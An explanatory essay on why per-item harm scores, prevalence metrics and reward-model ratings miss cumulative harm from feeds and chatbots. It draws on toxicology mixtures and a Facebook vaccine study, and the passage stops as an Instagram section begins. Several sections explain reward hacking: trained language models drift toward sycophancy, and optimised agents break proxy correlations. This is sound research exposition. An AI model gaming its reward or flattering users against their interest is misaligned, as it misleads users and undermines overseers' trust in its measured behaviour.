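# When per-item harm scores fail to predict harm to the person receiving them

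## What is a per-item harm score, and what counts as harm to the person?

An *item* is a single unit of what a social media feed or chatbot delivers, such as a post, a video or a reply. The companies that run these systems do much of their safety work one item at a time. A classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) or a human rater gives an item a *harm score*, a number for how harmful it is, and the company removes, demotes or refuses items that score above a *flagging threshold*. Chatbot developers also use these scores in training to make high-scoring replies rarer.

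A teenager may watch several hundred videos in a week, and someone going through a divorce may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Whether they end up worse off depends on everything they received, the order in which they received it, and their own circumstances. Item scores are quick and inexpensive to produce, so companies can use them to guide decisions, but the scores may not predict what happens to the person.

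### Ranking a feed and training a chatbot

A feed has more posts available than anyone will read, so the platform has to rank them. Meta says Facebook's system gathers the posts a user could see, collects signals about each one (such as who posted it and how the user treated similar posts), predicts how the user will respond, and combines the predictions into a relevance score. Over 100 models make these predictions. Most predict whether the user will click, comment, share or keep watching. Some draw on surveys about whether a post was worth the user's time.

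X (2026) has published the code of its For You feed, and the formula at its centre is short:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the probability that this user will take a given action on the post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. There are fifteen possible actions, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. X built the prediction model so that a post's result does not depend on the other posts being ranked at the same time. A later step marks down repeated posts by the same author, but X lists no similar step for repeated themes.

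A chatbot begins as a model that predicts the next word of a text. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that on ratings of its own replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rating stage. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

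Since people cannot rate every reply, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard mathematics. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

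If A's r is 1 higher than B's, raters should choose A about 73% of the time; if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Only the difference between two scores has meaning. The chatbot then learns to write replies with a high r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues note that many of these methods treat prompts as independent of one another. A prompt may contain the whole conversation so far, but the reward is for the next reply alone and doesn't count that reply's effect on later conversations.

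### From score to action

Suppose someone uploads a phone video of a street fight to Facebook. Among other signals, Meta estimates how likely a post is to contain graphic violence or break some other rule. If the video scores 0.95 and the threshold for removal is 0.9 (the numbers here are invented), Facebook leaves it out of the pool of posts to be ranked. At 0.6 it might stay in the pool but appear lower down, as "problematic" content. At 0.2 it competes on predicted engagement like any other post. X applies its filter for violence and gore near the end of the process, after ranking.

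A lower threshold catches more violating posts but also more innocent ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook, meaning that around 91% of the items Meta acted against had broken a rule. Roughly one action in eleven was an error.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to skip meals without her parents noticing, and it replies with tips. If the application's developer uses OpenAI's moderation tool, the reply goes to a classifier. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. One category covers instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. If the reply scores 0.85 in that category and is flagged, the developer's code can withhold it or send it to a human reviewer. An ordinary low-calorie recipe would probably score close to zero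 in every category and be shown to her immediately, even if it were the fortieth she had received that month.

A score is the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in the category, so a score of 0.85 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 0.425. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Accuracy also varies by category. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), accuracy, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect), ranges from 0.95 for sexual content down to 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

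*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from safety engineering. A *hazard* is a state in which some measured property has passed its safe limit, and *harm* is the bad experience that may follow. A flagged item is a hazard in this sense. The paper collects 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging whether AI systems meet ethical principles. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and 25% the interaction between user and output (a measure can fall into more than one category). Most of the measures concern fairness, transparency or privacy and date from before 2024, so the percentages are only a loose guide to how companies test consumer products today.

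### What prevalence counts

A company has an *item-level objective* if it tries to reduce the sum of its harm scores or the number of items above the threshold. An *outcome-level objective* is a target for what happens to the person, such as less distress or fewer false beliefs. The two can have similar names. In an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI introduced a test for "emotional reliance". The test checks whether replies contain anything that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment disallows, not whether users come to rely on ChatGPT. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported results for situations where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. The judge of a reply then takes more context into account, but is still judging the model's response.

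For feeds the best-known item-level measure is *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to items breaking the platform's rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the version that Pinterest computes every day:

prevalence = Σ (views of item × label) / Σ (views of item)

Pinterest samples what people saw on a given day and has a language model label each item 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it does not. It then reweights the sample to represent all views.

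Counting views instead of posts makes sense, because a vile post that nobody sees doesn't harm any reader. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Prevalence also includes violations that enforcement missed, because the sample comes from everything people saw. According to Meta, violent and graphic content made up between 0.20% and 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Half a year earlier it made up between 0.15% and 0.16%, and Meta attributes the rise to world events.

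The prevalence formula does not account for who saw the violating posts. Suppose 10,000 people each see 100 posts, and 0.2% of those million views are of violating posts. Prevalence is the same whether those 2,000 views are spread across 2,000 people, one each, or all belong to 20 people who saw nothing else. Pinterest can break its figure down by country, part of the app and age of content, but a dashboard with those breakdowns would not show the 20 people unless someone thought to look for them.

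Violations can also reach a large share of people while making up a small share of views. If 0.1% of views were violations and they fell at random, someone who saw 100 posts a day would have about an even chance of seeing at least one within a week. Surveys produce much bigger numbers because they count people rather than views. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a 2021 survey of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 that came out in a lawsuit. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called such self-reports "notoriously problematic", and they do depend on memory and on how respondents interpret the question. Still, 19% of people reporting such images is consistent with a prevalence far below 1% of views.

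The yes-or-no label also loses a lot of information. A borderline violation and an atrocious one both count as 1, and everything the rules permit counts as 0. Meta removes posts that encourage suicide, self-injury or eating disorders but allows people to discuss all three so that they can raise awareness and find support. That rule is defensible, but under it a person could spend a whole evening viewing permitted posts about eating disorders without adding to prevalence.

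### Harm as a comparison

Harm to the person needs a definition that does not run through the items. The usual one in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replace "without it" with a stated default action, because the sensible comparison varies: a placebo when the question is what a drug does, standard care when it is whether a doctor was negligent. With U for how well off the person is,

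harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U as things went)

where the average runs over what might have happened under the default. Benefit is the same expression with the two U's swapped, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the ordinary average effect.

Their medical example shows why it can be useful to keep harm and benefit separate. Half of all patients with some disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of everyone treated. Similarly, a feed with an average effect of zero could do nothing to anyone, or it could help many people a little and hurt a few badly. An experiment that gives the feed to one group and withholds it from another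 measures the average effect. It cannot by itself separate the harm from the benefit, because each person is observed either with the feed or without it, not both.

The choice of default can change the answer completely. Suppose a sixteen-year-old spends her evenings on a ranked feed that includes a lot of dieting videos. She scores 60 on a 100-point scale of body dissatisfaction, where higher is worse.

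| Alternative to the ranked feed | Her score under it | Effect of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| No feed; she sees friends instead | 50 | Harm of 10 points |
| A chronological feed of the accounts she follows, many of them fitness models | 65 | Benefit of 5 points |
| The same ranked feed without one dieting video | 60 | None that anyone could detect |

All three answers are correct. Her parents, who are deciding about the phone, need the comparison with no feed. A lawmaker who wants to restrict ranking needs the comparison with a chronological feed, which Facebook offers in a separate tab that shows the newest posts first. A moderator deciding about one video needs the comparison in the last row, which is also the most a per-item score can measure. The effects of a hundred such decisions add up to the effect of the whole feed only under further conditions. The claim that a feed is harmful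 is incomplete until someone names the alternative. The same is true of a chatbot, which might stand in for a search engine, a friend, a therapist or nothing.

### Which outcomes, over how long

The word "worse" must also refer to something measurable. Research on feeds and chatbots mostly concerns distress, body dissatisfaction, false belief (from a factual error to a full delusion), dependence, loneliness and lost skill (doing worse at a task unaided after leaving it to a machine). One of these can ease while another worsens. For example, an hour with a chatbot might relieve a person's loneliness that night but make them more dependent on it months later.

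Harms also differ in how long they take to arise. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on emotional harms from AI, uses this difference to distinguish three kinds. *Single-turn harm* comes from one bad output, such as a reply that encourages someone in a crisis to hurt themselves. *Multi-turn harm* comes from prolonged exposure, even if no single output is wrong. The paper's example from a feed is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommender system had shown the teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. *Long-term harm* takes longer still and changes the person's expectations, opinions and emotional judgement, often without their noticing. Single-turn harm is easier to distinguish from the other two than they are from each other, and the paper's summary table merges them. Ifländer and colleagues argue that content moderation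 and tests of single replies cover most single-turn harm, while training on ratings rewards what a rater can see in one response and not its cumulative effect.

They also sort harms by whether they affect the user, a group, third parties or society. A chatbot that tells one partner in a quarrel that they are entirely right may harm the other partner, who never used it. Much of what classifiers look for is harm to people other than the user. Instructions for a crime mainly endanger others, so a high score can be fully justified even if the reader is unharmed. From here on, "harm to the person" means harm to whoever receives the items.

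## When do item scores add up to the harm a person suffers?

Call the items that one person receives over some period x1, x2, …, xT, in the order they arrive. Let u stand for the person, including their age, health and circumstances. The harm to the person is then a function of the whole sequence:

H(x1, x2, …, xT; u)

H compares the person's situation with one fixed alternative, such as having no feed at all. It can be negative, since some items do people good. The item-level objective is simpler. A classifier gives each item a score s(x), and the company tries to reduce the total:

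S = s(x1) + s(x2) + … + s(xT)

S includes nothing about the person. Reordering the items, or replacing one with another that has the same score, leaves S unchanged but could change H. So a fall in S guarantees a fall in H only under further assumptions, and five are sufficient.

### Five conditions

Assume that effects add. Each item has its own effect h(x; u), and no item makes another more or less harmful, so

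H = h(x1; u) + h(x2; u) + … + h(xT; u)

Assume also that an item has the same effect on everyone, so that h(x; u) is just h(x). And assume that the score measures this effect, rather than whether the item breaks a rule, so that h(x) = k × s(x) for some positive number k. Substituting gives

H = k × S

and any change that lowers S lowers H in proportion.

That would complete the proof if companies totalled the scores of everything a person received before and after a change. More often, a company removes an item that scores 0.8 and counts this as an improvement. The person is better off only if earlier items don't affect later ones, so that the rest of the sequence stays the same, and if whatever replaces the removed item is less harmful. The replacement may be something the company never scores, such as another app, so even a total of all the company's scores would not include it.

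The condition on the score is hard to meet because ranking items correctly is not enough. Say two items each score 0.6 and do 1 unit of harm, while a third scores 0.9 and does 5 units. The scores rank the items correctly, but if a platform replaces the first two with the third, S falls from 1.2 to 0.9 while H rises from 2 to 5. Adding scores makes sense only if double the score means double the harm, which isn't true of a classifier's confidence. Most harm scores also can't go below zero, so a reply that helps someone scores the same as one that does nothing.

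Differences between people matter more because platforms personalise their feeds instead of showing items at random. Suppose a dieting video does 0.5 units of harm to the 2% of users with a history of eating disorders, and none to anyone else. A score of 0.01, the average across all users, correctly predicts the total harm to a random audience, though it is wrong for every individual viewer. But if the ranking system learns who watches such videos to the end, and half of the views go to that 2%, the average harm per view rises to 0.25, or 25 times the score.

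How a person responds to one item can change which items they see later. Suppose each dieting video someone watches leads the platform to show them, on average, half an extra dieting video the next day, and each extra video has the same effect. One video then eventually leads to one more (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), so its score covers only half of the harm it causes. A score can also overstate the harm, if people who stop seeing a topic in their feed search for it instead. Feedback of this kind changes which items a person sees, even if each item has a fixed effect, whereas additivity fails when an item's effect depends on the other items the person sees.

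When a platform removes a post from a feed, the next post in the ranking replaces it and may well be similar. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user may instead ask a doctor, or a forum where people swap fasting tips.

The five conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every item does some harm no matter what else the person has seen, then deleting items without replacing them lowers both S and H, even if effects do not add. The guarantee fails when a company raises some scores to lower others or replaces one theme with another, and ranking a feed consists almost entirely of such trades.

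### What a threshold discards

If all five conditions hold and k is 1, score and harm are the same number, so S measures harm perfectly. But prevalence and similar measures count the items above a flagging threshold instead of adding up their scores. With a threshold of 0.9, a feed of twenty items that score 0.1 each has a count of zero and does 2.0 units of harm. A feed with one item at 0.95 and nineteen harmless ones has a count of one and does 0.95 units. A company that minimises the count would choose the first feed, which does more than twice the harm.

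Trying to reduce the number of flagged items would also misdirect effort. Lowering an item's score from 0.89 to 0.10 prevents about forty times as much harm as lowering one from 0.91 to 0.89, but only the smaller reduction changes the count. In principle, someone who sees 300 items a week could receive nearly 270 units of harm without any item being flagged.

A threshold is still a sensible way to decide which items to remove, but the number of items above it predicts total harm well only if most of the harm comes from high-scoring items.

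### Twenty mild items

The next example drops additivity and keeps the other conditions. A person receives twenty items, and each scores 0.1. Each item does 0.1 units of harm by itself, and every pair of items on the same theme adds another 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

If the twenty items cover twenty themes, no pair shares a theme and the harm is 2.0. If they are all about dieting, all 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs do, and the harm is 2.0 + 0.05 × 190 = 11.5. The summed score is 2.0 for both feeds.

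| Feed | Same-theme pairs | Summed score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty themes, one item each | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five themes, four items each | 30 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Two themes, ten items each | 90 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| One theme, twenty items | 190 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so doubling the dieting feed to forty items raises the summed score from 2.0 to 4.0 but the harm from 11.5 to 43. Deleting one video from the original dieting feed prevents 1.05 units of harm, which is the video's own 0.1 plus 0.05 for each of the nineteen pairs it belonged to. Deleting the same video from the varied feed prevents only 0.1, and a moderator who looks only at the video cannot tell the two cases apart.

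Repetition might also weaken the effect. If each same-theme pair subtracted 0.005 units of harm instead, the dieting feed would do 1.05 units of harm, and the summed score would be nearly twice that. The size and direction of the pair term have to be measured, and they could differ between themes.

Better scores for single items would not solve the problem. Suppose a person watches two videos in an evening, each about either dieting or cooking, and that one of each is fine in either order but two of the same are not. The scores can take any values, and can even differ between the first slot and the second. The totals for "dieting, cooking" and "cooking, dieting" still add up to the same number as the totals for "dieting, dieting" and "cooking, cooking", because each pair of evenings uses all four scores once. So the two varied evenings cannot both score lower than the two repetitive ones.

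Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a general result that Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021 about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect numerical rewards. In any finite environment, there is some way to divide the possible strategies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest step can reproduce.

### Scores that depend on what came before

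A sum can still be exactly right if each score takes the whole history into account. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the construction, which here amounts to scoring each new item by the change it makes:

score of item t = H(x1, …, xt; u) − H(x1, …, xt−1; u)

In the dieting feed, the first video scores 0.10, the second 0.15 and the twentieth 1.05. The twenty scores sum to 11.5, as they should. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, this kind of score generally requires remembering the complete history. It also requires knowing H, and the company was using scores to avoid having to know H.

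Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a score based on the latest step is enough. The person's preferences between histories must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. For a plain sum with no discounting, the fifth axiom means that adding a given item to the front of a sequence changes its value by the same amount, whatever the sequence contains. A dieting video would have to do as much harm before nineteen other dieting videos as before nineteen football videos. In the twenty-item example, it does 1.05 units of harm before the dieting videos and 0.1 before the football videos.

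*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result in a different way. Representing preferences that obey the standard axioms may require a multiplier as well as a reward. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom.

Researchers sometimes deliberately rate replies without the conversation history. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sent prepared messages from simulated users in crisis to several chatbots and had a classifier rate each reply on a three-point scale. The study gave the classifier a description of the user's situation but not the conversation so far, so that a chatbot's earlier replies wouldn't affect the rating of its latest one. This is a reasonable way to test whether a reply suits the message it answers, but it can't identify a reply that would be harmless alone but adds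 to the harm of many similar ones.

### How toxicologists deal with mixtures

Toxicologists faced this problem long before feeds existed. People take in many chemicals at once, but most safety limits apply to one chemical at a time. Testing every possible mixture is impossible, so toxicologists try to predict a mixture's effect from its components, using two main models.

*Dose addition*, also called concentration addition, is for chemicals that act in the same way. It treats each one as a stronger or weaker version of the others. Let c be the amount of a chemical in the mixture, and D the amount that would produce a given effect if that chemical were alone. The mixture produces the effect when

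c1/D1 + c2/D2 + … + cn/Dn = 1

so half an effective dose of one chemical plus half an effective dose of another makes a whole one.

*Independent action* is for chemicals that act by unrelated routes. If each would produce an effect E by itself, as a fraction of the maximum, the effects combine in the same way as the probabilities of independent events:

E = 1 − (1 − E1)(1 − E2)…(1 − En)

A cruder method, effect summation, adds the separate effects, much as an item-level objective adds scores. It can give impossible answers. For ten chemicals that each produce 15% of the maximum response, it predicts a combined response of 150% of the maximum, while independent action predicts 80%.

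Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested these methods on eight weakly oestrogenic chemicals, including bisphenol A (used in plastics), parabens (used as preservatives) and genistein (found in soya). They measured the response of yeast cells engineered to react to oestrogen. They set each chemical's share of the mixture according to its potency so that none would dominate. Each chemical was below its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest dose at which an experiment detects no effect, and below the dose that produces 1% of the maximum response. Even with each chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the mixtures produced up to 40% of the maximum response. Dose addition predicted the results very well, while independent action and effect summation clearly underestimated them.

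The shape of the dose-response curve explains how this can happen. For example, eight chemicals might have the same curve, E = d²/(1 + d²), where d is the dose, and each might be given at the dose that produces a 1% effect. Effect summation predicts a combined effect of 8%, and independent action predicts slightly less. Under dose addition, the mixture is equivalent to one chemical at eight times the dose, which produces a 39% effect on this curve.

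No chemical has to make another more potent for this to occur. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on harmonised methodologies* calls a mixture additive when its components neither enhance nor diminish each other's toxicity. A mixture can meet that definition and still have an effect several times the sum of its separate effects. (By the definition of interaction used for items here, that would count as an interaction.)

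The finding also holds in fish. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, exposed male fathead minnows to five oestrogenic chemicals and measured vitellogenin, an egg-yolk protein. Dose addition predicted the response well, and the mixture had an effect even at concentrations where no single chemical did. Synergy, where chemicals have a larger combined effect than the additive models predict, seems uncommon. Domingo and Nadal (2026), in *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, put it at about 7% of the two-chemical mixtures that researchers have studied.

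Chemical regulators also face a version of the threshold problem. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the idea that limits for single substances also protect people from mixtures assumes that a chemical has no effect below its limit and that different chemicals act independently. European scientific committees have accepted that a level at which a study observed no adverse effect is not the same as a level with zero effect. A platform makes comparable assumptions if it treats unflagged items as safe in any number.

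Most regulation still deals with one substance at a time, although Domingo and Nadal note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines pesticides that share a mechanism when it sets limits for food. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) describes a proposal to extend this approach to chemicals that happen to end up in the same environment. The proposal borrows the EPA's idea of a "risk cup", which several exposures can overfill even if each is within its own limit. The equivalent for a feed might be a weekly allowance of dieting content for each person, and each item would use up a little of it.

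Dose addition also suggests a better way to use item scores. If similar items act like similar chemicals, harm rises with the total dose, though not in proportion to it. Summing scores that measured dose would then rank feeds correctly by harm. The platform would have to keep a separate total for each person and each theme, which prevalence does not provide.

Dieting content differs from chemicals in ways that limit the analogy. Toxicologists can measure the amount of bisphenol A in a sample and plot how cells respond to it alone, but dieting content has no natural unit of dose, and the effect of one video on one person is usually too small to measure. An item's effect can also depend on context. A recovery story might comfort someone who has just watched ten dieting videos, but give ideas about dieting to someone who had never considered it. A feed also adapts to what a person watched, whereas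 their exposure to a preservative does not usually depend on how they reacted to earlier doses. And people choose much of what they see because they enjoy it or find it useful, so an allowance that reduces harm could also deprive them of something they value. The toxicology shows that many exposures with no detectable effect individually can have a large effect together, but finding out whether dieting videos do the same requires evidence about people.

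Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers" case raises this problem in ethics. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the instruments used on a thousand victims by one notch. No single press makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, yet every victim ends up in severe pain. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, applies the case to a woman who hears a hundred mild remarks from strangers in the street. Parfit once thought that some cases require us to judge what people do together. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he withdrew this and argued that we never need to appeal to joint effects. On that view the torturers are still to blame, because each inflicts a thousandth of the agony on each of a thousand victims, which is as much pain in total as torturing one person.

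### Poor predictors, and good ones that stop working

A summed score may predict harm poorly among the feeds people receive today, so that feeds with higher totals are not more harmful. Or it may predict harm well at first, but stop doing so once a company optimises the score.

The twenty-item example can produce either failure. Suppose everyone's feed currently covers twenty themes, and some people's items are milder than others'. There are no same-theme pairs, so S predicts H perfectly. The platform then starts ranking for low scores. Dieting videos score 0.09 and everything else scores 0.10, so the platform fills the feed with dieting videos. S falls from 2.0 to 1.8, while H rises from 2.0 to 11.3. Earlier data could not have revealed the danger, because nobody had received a feed with only one theme. If some people's feeds had already been repetitive, S would have been a poor predictor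 from the start, and a study comparing scores with users' outcomes could have detected this.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this distinction precise. It defines a measure as a *proxy* for a goal if the two are positively correlated under a *base policy*, some ordinary pattern of behaviour before optimisation. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse result on the true goal than the base policy did. A measure that was unrelated to the goal from the start isn't a proxy, so its failure isn't reward hacking.

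Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The goal was to shorten commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Under the base policy, the self-driving cars drove roughly as people do, and higher speeds went with shorter commutes. After the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, that correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human ratings.

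*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a chatbot has three possible replies, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the replies score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable reply gets the highest reward. But the chatbot rarely gives that reply before training. If it does so 2% of the time, for example, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, which most people would consider excellent, and average acceptability is 0.74. Training that maximized the reward would lower that average to 0.40.

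According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), language models follow a similar course. Early in training, higher rewards go with better answers, but with further optimisation, superficial features come to dominate the score. One result can be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users against their interest.

Whether optimising an imperfect score helps or harms depends largely on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the mathematics. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error, selecting for extreme scores continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, selection favours items with large errors, and further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. A classifier that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is right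 about nearly everything but very wrong about a few items.

The two failures need different tests. A company can check whether a score predicts badly by comparing existing scores with how people are doing. But a score can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. So to check whether the score will still predict harm once it is being optimised, the company has to lower the scores for some people and measure what happens to them.

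A company can also limit how far training moves a chatbot from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the original can protect the true goal, and that the penalty must be larger when the score correlates more weakly with that goal. Chatbot training already includes a penalty based on how much the trained model's choice of words differs from the original's. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend also comparing the situations that the two models bring about. Over a long conversation, small changes to each reply can lead to situations that the original model would seldom have reached.

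## How much harm comes from items that no classifier flags?

If the effects of separate views add up, the total harm from one kind of content on a platform equals its harm per view multiplied by its number of views. Suppose 0.2% of views go to posts that break the rules, which is roughly Meta's figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook. There are then 499 views of permitted posts for every view of a violating one, so permitted posts would do more harm in total if their average harm per view were more than 1/499 of that of violating posts. Their average harm could well be below zero, since many permitted posts inform or amuse people. But a particular kind of permitted post can still do a lot of harm in total if it is slightly harmful and extremely common.

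To find out how much harm unflagged items cause, a researcher needs to know the effect of each view and the number of views. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effects of viewing links about COVID-19 vaccines and obtained the number of views.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, Science, 2024) starts with two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In the first, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to be vaccinated before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. Some pieces had much larger effects than others,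 but the effect did not vary significantly with a participant's age, gender, party or earlier intentions.

The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 articles that had circulated widely on Facebook. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar, favourable to one political party, or suggestive of a danger to health. Only the suggestion of a health danger consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the implied danger. A classifier that looks for false claims would therefore predict this outcome poorly.

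The researchers then identified 13,206 vaccine links that came out in the first three months of the US rollout (January to March 2021) and that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. They could not test them all, so they used crowd ratings and language-processing tools to predict each headline's effect from the 130 they had tested, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many people had seen the link, and averaged the result over the platform's roughly 233 million US users.

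CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that links fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Unflagged links that implied the vaccines were dangerous received hundreds of millions.

| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged but vaccine-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Views per US user | 0.04 | At least 1.7 |
| Effect of one view on vaccination intentions | About −1.3 points | Smaller |
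| Average effect per US user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The bottom row contains the study's estimates, and the flagged figures above it are calculated by division. The unflagged links had about 46 times the total effect of the flagged ones but less effect per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views. That comes to at least 400 million views, or 1.7 per user.

The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. It needed to lower vaccination intentions by only about 0.2 points per view to match the combined effect of the flagged links. The story was true, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scrolled past the headline would not have read that far.

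### What the estimate assumes

The calculation adds effects together, so a person's tenth sceptical headline counts as much as their first. The true effect could be smaller, because more headlines can't lower the intention of someone who has already decided against vaccination. It could also be larger if repetition makes a claim more believable. The estimate of −0.05 for flagged links is less sensitive to this assumption, since most users saw none of them and few can have seen many.

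The experiments also measured intentions straight after people had read a headline in a survey. On Facebook, a view may be a post that someone barely noticed, and its effect may fade before their vaccination appointment. Both problems would make the true figures closer to zero than −0.05 and −2.28. They matter less for the comparison, because reducing both figures by the same proportion leaves the ratio at 46. The ranking would reverse only if the researchers had overestimated the effect of unflagged links more than 46 times as much as the effect of flagged ones. Diminishing returns might account for part of that, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

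The total may be too low because it omits videos, photos and text-only posts. VaccineNation notes that the data covered only links.

The ratio comes from a period when Facebook was already demoting flagged links, which is one reason so few people saw them. If it had stopped, their views might have multiplied, and each view did more damage than a view of an unflagged link. So the small total for flagged content shows that flagging the same kind of content more thoroughly would have prevented little additional harm, not that flagging was pointless.

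The study's best-known number, 3 million people who might otherwise have been vaccinated, also depends on an assumption about how intentions translate into vaccinations. Allen explained the calculation in *Misleading headlines in mainstream media are more dangerous than outright fake news* (2024). A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people is about 5.3 million lost intentions. The researchers assumed, from other work, that uptake changes by 60% as much as intention, which gives about 3.2 million. Allen called the number "speculative". In a later interview with MIT, Allen described people who saw the content as 2.3 points less likely to get vaccinated. This overstates the result, because the 2.3 points are a fall in intentions averaged over all US users, including those who saw none of the content.

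Evidence on actual vaccination is weaker. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) combines county vaccination records, rather than stated intentions, with data on who was exposed to antivaccine tweets. It fits an epidemic model in which exposure can make people hesitant, so the causal effect comes from the model rather than an experiment. On intentions, the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that experiments suggest a small average effect. Allen, Watts and Rand agree about the size of the effect per exposure, but argue that a small effect matters when it is repeated over hundreds of millions of views.

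Scoring items one at a time can still work. Allen, Watts and Rand scored each headline by its predicted effect on intentions, then added up the scores. The failure came from scoring falsity and using a threshold that ignored reach. A platform could instead multiply each post's predicted effect by its expected audience and review the posts with the largest products first. Allen has proposed something similar, that platforms first review the sources with the most followers.

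Whether to act on such a score is a separate question, because the Tribune story was accurate and people have reasons to want news about possible side effects. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes the researchers as calling the choice between free expression and preventing this kind of harm "an extremely challenging normative question". Rand advised newspaper editors to ask whether a headline will mislead people, as well as whether it is false.

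### Body-image posts on Instagram

An average over 233 million people cannot show whether the people most affected by mild content also see more of it. Meta's researchers examined this on Instagram in an internal study, which Reuters obtained and reported in October 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the Reuters article in full.

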